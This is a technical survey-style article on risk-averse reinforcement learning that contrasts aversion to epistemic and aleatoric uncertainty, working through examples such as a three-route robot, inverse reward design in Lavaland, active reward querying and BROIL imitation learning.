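# Experiments in which aversion to epistemic and to aleatoric uncertainty lead to different policies

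## Two kinds of uncertainty and two kinds of caution

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. A risk-averse agent accepts a lower average reward in exchange for protection against bad results, which can arise from two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the agent does not know about the reward or how its environment responds, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in outcomes that remains even when the agent knows the reward and the environment completely.

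*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of an automated taxi that faces both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. At the start of the day the taxi does not know which roads are busy, and it finds out by driving on them. Traffic lights and pedestrians keep causing random delays no matter how long it drives. The road through the city centre has the shortest expected journey time, but on some days heavy traffic and a run of red lights coincide and make the journey extremely long.

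Researchers can make an agent cautious about either kind of uncertainty, or both. Most of the experiments relevant to whether this choice changes behaviour date from 2017 to 2023, and few ran both kinds of cautious agent side by side. In the rest, the experimenters ran only one kind, and we can only use the formulas to predict what the other would have done.

### Returns, hypotheses and variance

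The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Its main parts are the states of the environment, the actions the agent can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The return Z is the total reward the agent collects over an episode. Z can vary between episodes even under a fixed policy, because transitions and rewards can be random.

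An agent seldom knows the transition function or the reward function exactly. Let θ stand for whatever it does not know, and call each possible value of θ a hypothesis. The agent starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it by Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of θ proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed data if θ is true. Together, the new probabilities are called the posterior.

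The return now varies in two ways. Under any one hypothesis Z still scatters around its average, E[Z | θ], and that scatter is aleatoric. The average itself shifts from hypothesis to hypothesis, and that shift is epistemic. The law of total variance adds the two:

Var(Z) = Var_θ(E[Z | θ]) + E_θ[Var(Z | θ)]

The term Var_θ(E[Z | θ]) is the variance of the average return across hypotheses, and it vanishes once the agent knows θ. The term E_θ[Var(Z | θ)] is the variance within a hypothesis, averaged over the posterior, and the randomness it measures remains even when the agent knows θ. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used this identity to split the variance of the predictions of a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one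 fixed set.

The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the chosen model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict its toss better than chance, even though a coin toss is the standard example of pure chance. A more detailed model would therefore treat some of the uncertainty about the toss as epistemic rather than aleatoric.

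The phrase "more data would reduce it" also needs a qualification. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two possible inputs and one hidden bit. At one input, the labels are fair coin flips independent of the bit. At the other, the label equals the bit. A learner whose training examples all come from the first input learns nothing about the bit, even from a million examples, while a single label from the second input reveals it. So epistemic uncertainty shrinks with data of the right kind, and more of the same data may do nothing. This matters for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset with no further interaction, because the dataset may not cover the situations the agent is ignorant about.

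Researchers disagree about what "epistemic" means. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed its hypotheses down to two, which make contradictory predictions with certainty. The learner has a great deal of epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement among hypotheses, but almost none if it means the number of hypotheses remaining. The variance formula above measures disagreement, and nearly all the cautious agents that researchers have built on it use that definition too.

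### Four agents

To make an agent cautious, one replaces the average return with a risk measure, written ρ, which turns the distribution of returns into a single score for the agent to maximise. The crudest is the worst-case return. Another is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The most common in recent work is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst outcomes that make up a stated fraction of the probability, such as the worst 10%. At 100%, CVaR equals the ordinary mean, and as the fraction shrinks it approaches the worst case. Some papers write the worst 10% as 0.1 and others as 0.9, so it is safest to state the fraction in words.

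With Z, θ and ρ in hand, four agents differ only in where the risk measure goes:

- The risk-neutral agent maximises E[Z], the average over everything.
- The aleatoric-averse agent maximises E_θ[ρ(Z | θ)]. It applies the risk measure to the outcomes under each hypothesis and then averages the scores over hypotheses.
- The epistemic-averse agent maximises ρ_θ(E[Z | θ]). It averages the outcomes under each hypothesis and then applies the risk measure across hypotheses.
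- The jointly averse agent maximises ρ(Z). It pools all outcomes under all hypotheses into one distribution and penalises the total spread, whatever its source.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is risk-neutral in this sense. Its standard objective, the expected return, averages over random outcomes and does not treat ignorance separately, as *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) observes.

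The puddle world in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) illustrates aversion to spread in outcomes. A risk-neutral agent walks straight through a high-variance puddle. Two agents with a variance penalty go round it, and their returns have 40–50% lower variance at a comparable mean.

Much of the work on epistemic aversion is called robustness. A robust Markov decision process contains a set of plausible transition functions, and the agent maximises its expected return under the worst of them. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains that this approach is averse to epistemic uncertainty but neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty, since it uses only the expected value within each model. Rigter considers this natural where the agent will carry out the policy many times, because good and bad luck then average out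 but errors in the model do not.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) puts the robust agent and several related agents into one family, all of the form ρ_θ(E[Z | θ]) with an uncertain transition function. Using the worst case as ρ gives the robust agent, a quantile gives percentile optimisation, and the average gives risk neutrality. The paper also proves that, under broad assumptions, dynamic programming, the step-by-step method that makes ordinary decision processes easy to solve, works only if ρ is the worst case, the best case or the average. Choices between the worst case and the average, such as CVaR, are less extreme but require more complex methods or an approximation, which may be part of the reason why so many epistemic-averse agents use the worst case.

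For joint aversion, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes take CVaR of the total return under the agent's beliefs about the environment, and show that this equals the expected return against an imaginary adversary. The adversary can make bad hypotheses more probable, and bad transitions more probable within each hypothesis, but the product of the two distortions is limited. For the worst 10%, it may not raise the probability of any course of events more than tenfold. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, instead nest two risk measures, applying one to the outcomes within each hypothesis and the other to the resulting scores. The two constructions give the same number when ρ is the worst case, but in general differ when ρ is CVaR.

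### A robot with three routes

A small example pulls the four agents apart. A robot must cross a room once and has three routes.

The unfamiliar tile is worth +5, 0 or −8, and the robot gives each value a probability of one third. The tile's value never changes, but the robot does not know which of the three it is. The mean is (5 + 0 − 8) / 3 = −1.

The slippery tile is familiar. Half the time the robot crosses it and loses nothing, and half the time the robot slips and loses 6. The mean for this tile is (0 − 6) / 2 = −3, whichever hypothesis about the unfamiliar tile is true.

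The detour costs 4 for certain.

By the law of total variance, the unfamiliar tile has a variance of (36 + 1 + 49) / 3, or about 28.7, all of it epistemic. The slippery tile has a variance of 9, all of it aleatoric, and the detour has no variance. When ρ is the worst case, the agents score the routes as follows.

| Agent | Unfamiliar tile | Slippery tile | Detour | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
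| Risk-neutral | −1 | −3 | −4 | unfamiliar tile |
| Aleatoric-averse | −1 | −6 | −4 | unfamiliar tile |
| Epistemic-averse | −8 | −3 | −4 | slippery tile |
| Jointly averse | −8 | −6 | −4 | detour |

The aleatoric-averse agent takes the worst outcome under each hypothesis and averages them. On the unfamiliar tile, each hypothesis allows only one outcome, so the worst outcomes are +5, 0 and −8, and their average is still −1. On the slippery tile, the worst outcome is −6 under every hypothesis. The agent therefore steps onto the unfamiliar tile, where it might lose 8. This looks reckless, and it happens because the agent is cautious about chance but not about its own ignorance.

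The epistemic-averse agent averages the outcomes under each hypothesis, then judges each tile by its worst hypothesis. This gives −3 for the slippery tile, which averages −3 under every hypothesis, and −8 for the unfamiliar tile. The jointly averse agent pools the outcomes from all hypotheses. It finds a possible −8 on the unfamiliar tile and a possible −6 on the slippery one, so it accepts a loss of 4 to avoid both.

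The three cautious agents make the same choices as before under CVaR at any fraction below two thirds, so the result doesn't depend on such an extreme worst case. At the worst 50%, for example, the unfamiliar tile scores about −5.3 for an agent that counts epistemic spread, because the worst half of the probability consists of the whole third at −8 and a further sixth at 0. The slippery tile scores −6 for an agent that counts aleatoric spread.

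The strength of the aversion does matter, though. Suppose ρ is the mean minus a weight times the variance. At a weight of 0.2, the agents take the same routes as in the table. At 0.05, the epistemic-averse agent scores the unfamiliar tile at −1 − 0.05 × 28.7, or about −2.4, which is still higher than −3, and all four agents walk onto it. An experiment that used only this weight would find no difference between the kinds of caution.

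The example also fails to separate the risk-neutral agent from the aleatoric-averse one, since both take the unfamiliar tile. If that tile is closed, the risk-neutral agent takes the slippery tile, with an expected −3, while the aleatoric-averse agent takes the detour at −4 to avoid a possible −6. The epistemic-averse agent now makes the same choice as the risk-neutral one, and the jointly averse agent makes the same choice as the aleatoric-averse one. A single test can therefore distinguish some pairs of agents but not others.

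Finally, it matters that the unfamiliar tile's value is fixed, though unknown. Benyamine and colleagues distinguish static models, which are drawn once, from resampled ones, which are drawn afresh at every step. If the robot must commit in advance to 100 crossings, a static unfamiliar tile will yield a total of +500, 0 or −800. The slippery tile will yield about −300, with a standard deviation of only 30, because the slips average out. If the unfamiliar tile's value were redrawn at each crossing, its results would average out too, and it would pose the same kind of risk as the slippery tile, with a better mean. A robot free to change its mind has a further advantage with the static tile, because it learns the tile's value from one crossing, whereas even after a thousand crossings of the slippery tile it could not predict whether it would slip on the next.

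### What a clean comparison requires

To show that the two kinds of caution lead to different policies, an experiment should compare agents that differ only in where they apply the risk measure. The agents need the same environment, data and posterior, and the same risk measure over the same range of strengths. The experiment also needs a risk-neutral agent as a baseline, and the environment must contain a choice for which the agents' formulas give different answers. Very few published experiments meet all these requirements.

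An objective's name is a poor guide to which kind of uncertainty it penalizes. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) compares an "aleatory" and an "epistemic" objective, replacing ρ with a utility function U that weighs losses more heavily than gains. The epistemic objective averages U(E[Z | θ]) over the hypotheses, which is epistemic aversion as defined above. The aleatory objective averages E[U(Z) | θ] over the hypotheses, and the paper describes it as sensitive only to randomness within each model. But that average equals E[U(Z)], which doesn't distinguish randomness within each model from uncertainty about θ, so an agent that maximizes it is jointly averse.

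We can confirm this on the three routes by taking U(x) = −e^(−x), which is in the family of utilities they use, and converting each average utility back into the certain return that would be equally good. The "aleatory" objective then values the unfamiliar tile at −6.9, the slippery tile at −5.3 and the detour at −4, so the robot takes the detour. To get an aleatoric-averse agent, one must convert back into a certain return within each hypothesis, before averaging over hypotheses. The robot then chooses the unfamiliar tile, because its value goes back to −1.

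*SENTINEL* compares its nested risk measure with an "additive" one. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues prove that the additive measure amounts to a plain average over the hypotheses, so in theory their additive agent is averse only to aleatoric uncertainty, although the name suggests caution of both kinds.

An agent also loses the distinction if it discards its posterior before applying caution. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes tested this in a betting game where the player starts with 10 units and has six chances to bet, at odds that are unknown but probably favourable. One agent replaced its beliefs about the odds with their average and then maximised CVaR at the worst 3%. In the worst 3% of 2,000 episodes, it finished with a mean of 0 units, having lost everything. An agent with the same goal that kept its full beliefs finished with a mean of 10 units in its worst 3%, the same as it started with.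 Averaging the odds made a long run of losses look far less probable than it was, because it left out the chance that the odds were bad throughout the game.

Epistemic and aleatoric variance also bias estimates of each other. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements et al., 2019) proves that the spread of outcomes predicted by one sampled model is a biased estimate of aleatoric variance while the posterior is wide. An agent that penalises this spread may look averse to aleatoric uncertainty but be responding partly to epistemic uncertainty.

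Researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble of models on the same data and measuring how much they disagree. Young argues that this disagreement depends more on the training procedure than on the agent's actual ignorance. In one regime, the disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty doesn't change. In another, it equals the random differences among the models' starting weights, multiplied by a scale that depends on a training setting. An ensemble penalty is therefore evidence about epistemic aversion only to the extent that someone has checked that the models disagree where the agent is actually ignorant.

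The experiments use a few designs, and each can support a different conclusion. In uncertain-reward tests, the agent treats the proxy reward (the reward function the designer wrote, as opposed to the one intended) only as evidence about the true reward. One example is Lavaland, a grid of terrain tiles where lava appears after the designer has written the reward function. Such a test can show that epistemic aversion changes the agent's route. Experimenters can measure what an aleatoric-averse agent would do only by running one, but if nothing in the grid is random under any hypothesis, the formula implies that this agent behaves like the risk-neutral one, because it has nothing to avoid.

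Purpose-built simulations put noise in one place and novelty in another, so an agent's route is direct evidence of what it avoids. They give the sharpest contrast between the two kinds of caution, but in an environment designed to produce it.

In an ablation, the researcher removes one component of a method to see what it contributed. Removing one kind of caution from an agent averse to both kinds of uncertainty shows whether that kind affected the method's performance. But it also makes the agent less cautious overall, so a drop in performance might be due mostly to the amount of caution removed rather than the kind.

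Separate controls avoid that problem because the experimenter can raise one kind of caution while lowering the other. Depeweg and colleagues gave their agent one weight for the epistemic part of the variance and another for the aleatoric part, using the same learned model and the same simulated runs for both. Setting one weight to zero leaves the agent with only one kind of caution, and equal weights make it an ordinary jointly averse agent. This design comes closest to the clean comparison, but unlike the formulas above, it applies the penalty to the cost at each time step rather than to the total cost. The agent can therefore be penalized for fluctuations that would have cancelled out by the end of the episode.

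## Gridworld tests in which the reward is uncertain

An agent may encounter situations that the designer of its reward function did not anticipate. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her proxy reward assigns it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it.

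In inverse reward design, the robot treats the proxy reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It infers which true reward functions would have led her to write this proxy, given the map she was designing for, then plans cautiously over all of them.

### The proxy reward as evidence

The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. To turn this into a formula, describe each path ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of dirt cells and grass cells it crosses. The true reward of a path is w·φ(ξ), a weighted sum of its features, and the robot doesn't know the weights w. Alice writes down proxy weights v. Let F(v) be the average feature counts that a robot optimising v would collect on the training map. The probability that Alice writes v when her true weights are w is then

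P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · w·F(v))

The product w·F(v) is the true reward that the proxy would earn in training, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at a large β she nearly always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the posterior over the true weights:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·F(v)) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) is the integral of exp(β · w·F(u)) over every proxy u that Alice could have written. We divide by Z(w) because some possible true weights would give every proxy a high score, and Alice's choice is no evidence for those weights.

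In a made-up example, Alice chooses between two proxies, and each step has a reward of −1. With "avoid grass", the robot crosses 8 cells of dirt. With "ignore grass", it takes a shorter route of 6 cells, 4 of them grass. If Alice dislikes grass, each grass cell subtracts another 2, so the two routes are worth −8 and −14 to her. If she doesn't mind grass, they are worth −8 and −6. With β = 1, she writes "avoid grass" with a probability of 99.8% in the first case and 11.9% in the second. A robot that started with even odds and received "avoid grass" should then have a posterior probability of about 89% that she dislikes grass.

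The robot's beliefs about lava don't change if its prior treats the weights as independent. There is no lava on the training map, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in F(v) and in every term of Z(w). The proxy might contain a number for lava, but Alice would have seen the same behaviour in training with any other number there, so the robot learns nothing from that number.

Z(w) is very expensive to compute, because finding F(u) for each possible proxy means solving a planning problem, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies, plus a term for the candidate w itself. The other integrates over paths instead of proxies:

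Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This second version amounts to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. The robot solves the training map with Alice's proxy, records the feature counts, and infers the reward function as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld (a map divided into square cells) with four kinds of terrain: dirt, grass, target and lava. Their training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, apart from the target. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

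In the side-effect condition, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. The experimenters drew the proxy weights at random, and training gives the robot no reason to trust the weight on lava.

The reward-hacking condition uses six features, three from each of two sensors. In training, both sensors correctly identify dirt, grass and target. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A robot that takes its proxy literally may head for the lava if the proxy relies on the sensor that reads it as the target. The posterior is wide here too, for a slightly different reason. In training, the two "target" features always appear together, so only the sum of their weights affects behaviour. The evidence constrains that sum but not its division between the sensors, which determines a cell's value when they disagree.

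Both conditions are unrealistic because someone has built features from which the robot can recognize something new. In the other two conditions, the robot sees only 50 noisy numbers per cell, generated by the cell's terrain. Alice intends rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation condition, the experimenters fit a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier condition, a classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy then assigns a reward based on the label. The classifier has no label for lava, so it assigns lava one of these three labels.

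### Planning for the worst sampled reward

A wide posterior doesn't make the robot careful by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in their appendix that maximising the expected reward over the posterior is the same as planning with the average weights, which throws away the uncertainty they had worked to obtain. Their robot instead draws a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. It can do this in two ways:

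- Per trajectory: choose the path ξ that maximises min_i w_i·φ(ξ). One sampled weight vector has to be the worst for the path as a whole.
- Per step: choose the path that maximises Σ_t min_i w_i·φ(s_t), where s_t is the cell at step t. Each step gets its own worst case.

The per-step rule is more pessimistic than the per-trajectory rule. Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar terrains, worth +5 and −5 under one sample and −5 and +5 under the other. The per-trajectory rule scores the path at 0, its total under both samples. The per-step rule takes the worst value for each terrain and scores the path at −10, a total that neither sample allows. If movement is deterministic, an agent using the per-trajectory rule is the epistemic-averse agent with the worst case as its risk measure, while the per-step rule also penalises disagreements between samples that cancel out over the path.

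The per-step rule nonetheless gave substantially more reliable results. The experimenters suspect this is because they had only a finite sample of weights. Under the per-step rule, one sampled set of weights can supply the worst case for lava and another the worst case for grass, whereas the per-trajectory rule needs a single set that is worst for every terrain at once. If they are right, the extra pessimism made up for sparse sampling, and a better sample might remove the advantage.

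Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding the same constant to the features of every option can change a worst-case plan, although it doesn't affect the posterior under either approximation or the choices of an agent that maximises expected reward. For example, suppose one action is worth 12 under one hypothesis and 4 under another, and a second action is worth 2 and 5. The worst cases are 4 and 2, so the robot takes the first action. If rewards are instead measured relative to the second action, which leaves Alice's preferences unchanged, the first action is worth 10 or −1 and the second is worth 0 under both hypotheses, so the robot takes the second action.

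Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. Setting the value of the starting cell to zero gives the robot a reason to stay put when it is very uncertain. Using the average features from the training map makes it fall back on the kind of path it would have taken in training. The last option subtracts log ∫ exp(w_i·φ(ξ)) dξ from each sampled reward, which corrects for how much reward the map offers under that sample. The training average worked best. The experimenters put this down to the similarity of the training and test maps, where the robot can usually still find a familiar kind of path, and expect the right choice to depend on the situation. (In imitation learning, a demonstrator's performance can serve as the reference instead.)

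They made these comparisons in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions before running the full experiment. The main results for those two conditions therefore come from a planner chosen for doing well in them. The conditions with 50-dimensional observations are a fairer test, since they weren't used to choose the planner.

### Which kind of caution Lavaland tested

In the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, the robot using inverse reward design touched lava in a smaller share of runs than a robot that took the proxy reward literally. The result was essentially the same with raw observations, even though the robot had no feature for lava. The paper shows these shares in a bar chart without printed values, with a scale marked up to 40% of runs for the first two conditions and 80% for the other two.

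Both robots did worse in the classifier condition. There was a fair chance that the classifier would mistake at least one lava cell for the target, which hurt the literal robot. The cautious robot did badly because it had to find a linear reward that explained behaviour on already-classified terrain and also work out where that reward was unreliable. An epistemic-averse agent can avoid only what is uncertain under its posterior, so here it could fail to avoid new terrain that the classifier had confidently labelled as familiar.

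The main experiment compared the cautious robot only with the literal optimiser, which has no uncertainty about the reward. The two robots therefore differ in both their beliefs and their caution. A risk-neutral agent that used the cautious robot's posterior but planned on the average weights would have separated the two effects. If the prior for the lava weight is centred on zero, the formula implies that the risk-neutral agent would treat lava as neutral ground and cross it whenever it lay on the best route.

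Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran no aleatoric-averse arm either, so the result here is derived, not measured. Movement appears to be deterministic, because the robot moves in four directions, the paper mentions no chance of slipping, and the planner picks a single path in advance. Each cell's reward is fixed once the weights are. The noise in the 50-dimensional observations doesn't change this, provided that the robot reads the cells before it plans. Each path therefore has only one possible return under any one hypothesis about the weights, and an aleatoric-averse agent has no spread to penalise. It plans on the mean reward, as the risk-neutral agent does, and is no better at avoiding lava.

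The jointly averse agent behaves like the epistemic-averse agent because all the spread in its pooled returns comes from disagreement among hypotheses. Lavaland can distinguish agents that are averse to epistemic uncertainty from those that aren't, but it can't show whether aversion to random outcomes would have any further effect.

Gridworlds with an "uncertain reward" can call for different kinds of caution, depending on whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a gridworld "with reward uncertainty" in which the uncertainty is aleatoric. An ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and a slippery cell gives a random reward between −12 and 10. If the draws are uniform, a slippery cell also averages −1, so an agent that knows the odds has no reason to avoid it if it is risk-neutral or averse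 only to epistemic uncertainty. An agent averse to aleatoric uncertainty would avoid it.

### The cost of avoiding the unfamiliar

Worst-case planning avoids unfamiliar terrain whether it is good or bad. If an unfamiliar cell could be worth −10 or +10, its worst case is −10 whatever its true value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. The Lavaland experiment could not measure this missed reward, because its only unfamiliar terrain was harmful and its outcome measure counted contact with lava, not reward.

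They also note that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, for example, probably no linear reward would represent what Alice wants. The robot would then be acting cautiously with respect to a set of hypotheses that were all wrong.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) proposes to remedy excessive caution by having the agent ask the designer a series of questions. Each question offers several candidate reward functions, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent chooses the questions whose answers it expects to be most informative, and updates its posterior over reward functions after each answer.

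*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended this to groups of environments and added a cautious planner. The agent works on 12 × 12 grids and collects the maps it encounters into batches. It asks the designer the same question for every map in a batch, since a reward function that works on one map may fail on another. It then carries its updated posterior into the next batch.

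When the agent asked about a single map, it came close to optimal performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. When it asked about batches of maps, it found the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. This fits Young's point about the right kind of data, because if a single map can't distinguish two reward functions, more questions about that map won't either.

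Liampas also made the comparison that Lavaland lacks, between a planner that maximised the average reward over the posterior and one that penalised spread, both using the same posterior. He tried two kinds of penalty: subtracting the variance, with a weight of 1 or 100, and taking the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards in each cell. The variance penalty with a weight of 1 gave the best combination of low variance and low regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and that of a planner that knows the true reward function.

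Early on, the cautious planner took routes whose reward varied less across the posterior, but it earned much less true reward than the average-reward planner. The gap closed abruptly when the posterior settled on the true reward, which was also when the average-reward planner became optimal. In another run, Liampas introduced new features with each batch. The agent needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance. While it was very uncertain, the variance of the cautious planner's return was almost half that of the average-reward planner.

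The gap vanishes once the agent knows the reward, as the formula for epistemic aversion predicts. Aversion to random outcomes would not fade this way, but Liampas describes no slipping on his grids, so he did not test this.

The lower variance is limited evidence of safety because it is measured across the agent's own hypotheses, which is close to what the cautious planner was built to reduce, and the experiment did not count disasters under the true reward. The lost reward is a real drawback. In some maps, the more heavily cautious planners stayed near the start instead of heading for the goal, a failure Liampas calls "blindness to success".

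He also simulated the human answers with a program that knew the true reward and usually chose the candidate that earned the most. A real designer would have to judge reward functions without knowing the true one, so the posterior might narrow more slowly, and caution would then reduce the agent's reward for longer.

### Gridworlds from 2026

Newer work has put caution about rewards into larger learning systems, but the most informative tests for this question are still small grids. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, appears at first to have compared the two kinds of caution directly. The grid contains a trap cell that pays a proxy reward of +4, though the true objective penalises it, and a goal worth +10. Five estimates of each action's value form an ensemble, and three simulated annotators rate each action. The agent divides an action's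 average value by

1 + λ(α·σ_m + β·σ_h)

where σ_m is the spread among the ensemble's estimates, σ_h is the spread among the annotators' ratings, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and α and β weight its two parts. Singha calls σ_m epistemic and σ_h aleatoric. On the 6 × 6 grid, ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error, hit the trap 16.2 times on average in the final evaluation. The agent that penalised only ensemble disagreement hit it 4 times, the one that penalised only annotator disagreement hit it 9 times, and the full method almost never did.

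An agent that computed the ensemble's disagreement but ignored it when choosing actions still hit the trap 14.8 times. This matches the point in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* that uncertainty does little to protect an agent that plans using the average of its reward estimates.

The difference between 4 and 9 hits is weak evidence about epistemic and aleatoric caution, however. The annotators' spread comes from how Singha programmed them to rate the trap, not from random outcomes. One gives steady ratings centred on the true cost, another consistently rates the trap as moderately attractive, and the third gives erratic ratings. Part of the spread is therefore a fixed disagreement about what the reward should be, and the programming guarantees that there is spread at the trap. The ensemble may instead fail to flag the trap, because members that all learn from the same misleading proxy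 can come to agree that the trap is good. The test also has the usual weakness of an ablation, since removing either term lowers the total penalty.

The trap counts also need care, because Singha gives two figures for the full method on the 10 × 10 grid, 10 hits over the final 100 episodes in one table and 274 in another.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) includes a much cleaner test as an illustration in an appendix. The agent infers a posterior over rewards from expert behaviour. On a small grid with deterministic movement, it knows the reward of every tile almost exactly, except for one, where its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After a single demonstration that doesn't settle whether that tile is worth crossing, the agent must choose between a short cut through it and a detour.

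An agent that plans on the mean reward values the short cut at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it crosses the tile. Another that plans on the mean minus two standard deviations values the short cut at only 2.7 and takes the detour. The two agents have the same map and posterior and differ only in this penalty for uncertainty, so the change of route is due to epistemic aversion. The experiment again did not include an agent averse to aleatoric uncertainty. Such an agent would take the short cut, because nothing on this grid is random once the reward is known and the derivation for Lavaland therefore applies here too.

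As in the three-route example, the agent's choice of route depends on the strength of its aversion. The penalty of two standard deviations lowered the value of the short cut by 5.3. If the penalty barely changes the value of the detour, the agent switches routes at a penalty of roughly one standard deviation.

The effect was much smaller when the uncertainty wasn't concentrated on a single decisive tile. Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8 × 8 grids, gave the agent five short demonstrations on each, and compared planning for the average reward with planning for the worst 10% of the posterior, using CVaR. They ran the comparison with posteriors from ValueWalk, a slow sampling method that they treat as the reference, and from QVIRL, their own faster approximation. On the scale below, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. Averages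 over the posterior can exceed 100 because the scale is based on the true reward.

| Posterior | Agent plans for | Return under true reward | Average over posterior | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | worst 10% | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | worst 10% | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the reference posterior, caution raised the worst-10% score by 2.2 points, which is less than the standard error of either figure, and left the true return almost unchanged. With the approximate posterior, caution raised the worst-10% score by 0.7 points and lowered the average return by nearly 17 points. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that their approximation captures the tail of the posterior, which a cautious agent relies on, less accurately than the mean.

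On these grids, a random action replaces the robot's chosen one 10% of the time, so an aleatoric-averse agent might no longer act like a risk-neutral one. The experiment averages over this randomness before applying CVaR across rewards, so its cautious agent is epistemic-averse. The experiment did not include an aleatoric-averse agent on the same grids, so it does not compare the two kinds of aversion.

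## Imitation learning from ambiguous demonstrations

In imitation learning, an agent learns a task from demonstrations, which helps when the designer can't write down a good reward function. Demonstrations leave the reward uncertain too, because infinitely many reward functions usually fit them, and these functions may assign different rewards in situations the demonstrator never encountered.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares a self-driving car that detects a strange object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that encounters an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, because a mistake could be catastrophic. A mistake by the vacuum cleaner would do much less harm. The paper's method, BROIL, therefore lets the user set how cautious the agent is about its uncertainty over the reward.

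Other imitation methods from the same period are averse to randomness in outcomes instead. A 2021 study ran both kinds on the same tasks, but the comparison was imperfect.

### Mixing the average with the worst rewards

BROIL starts from a posterior over reward functions. When there are demonstrations, Brown and colleagues obtain it by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Let Q_R(s, a) be the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s if R is the true reward function. The demonstrator is assumed to pick actions with probability

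P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β · Q_R(s, a))

so better actions are more likely, but mistakes are possible. As in inverse reward design, a larger β means a more competent human. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, and a sampling algorithm draws a few thousand reward functions from it.

Let v(π, R) be the expected return of policy π if R is true. BROIL chooses the policy that maximises

λ · E_R[v(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_R[v(π, R)]

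The agent is risk-neutral at λ = 1. At λ = 0, it considers only the worst reward functions, up to a stated fraction, and values in between mix the two goals.

Since v(π, R) already averages over random outcomes, BROIL is risk-neutral towards them. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes by tossing a coin once on Monday for the whole week, or by tossing it before every trip. Both plans have the same expected number of trips on each route, so BROIL gives them the same score. But if one route is better than the other, the week's total reward varies much more with the single toss.

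These expected counts also make BROIL easy to compute. Let u(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The expected return is then Σ R(s, a) · u(s, a), which is linear in the counts. CVaR for the worst fraction q can be written as

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − (1/q) · E[max(0, σ − v)] }

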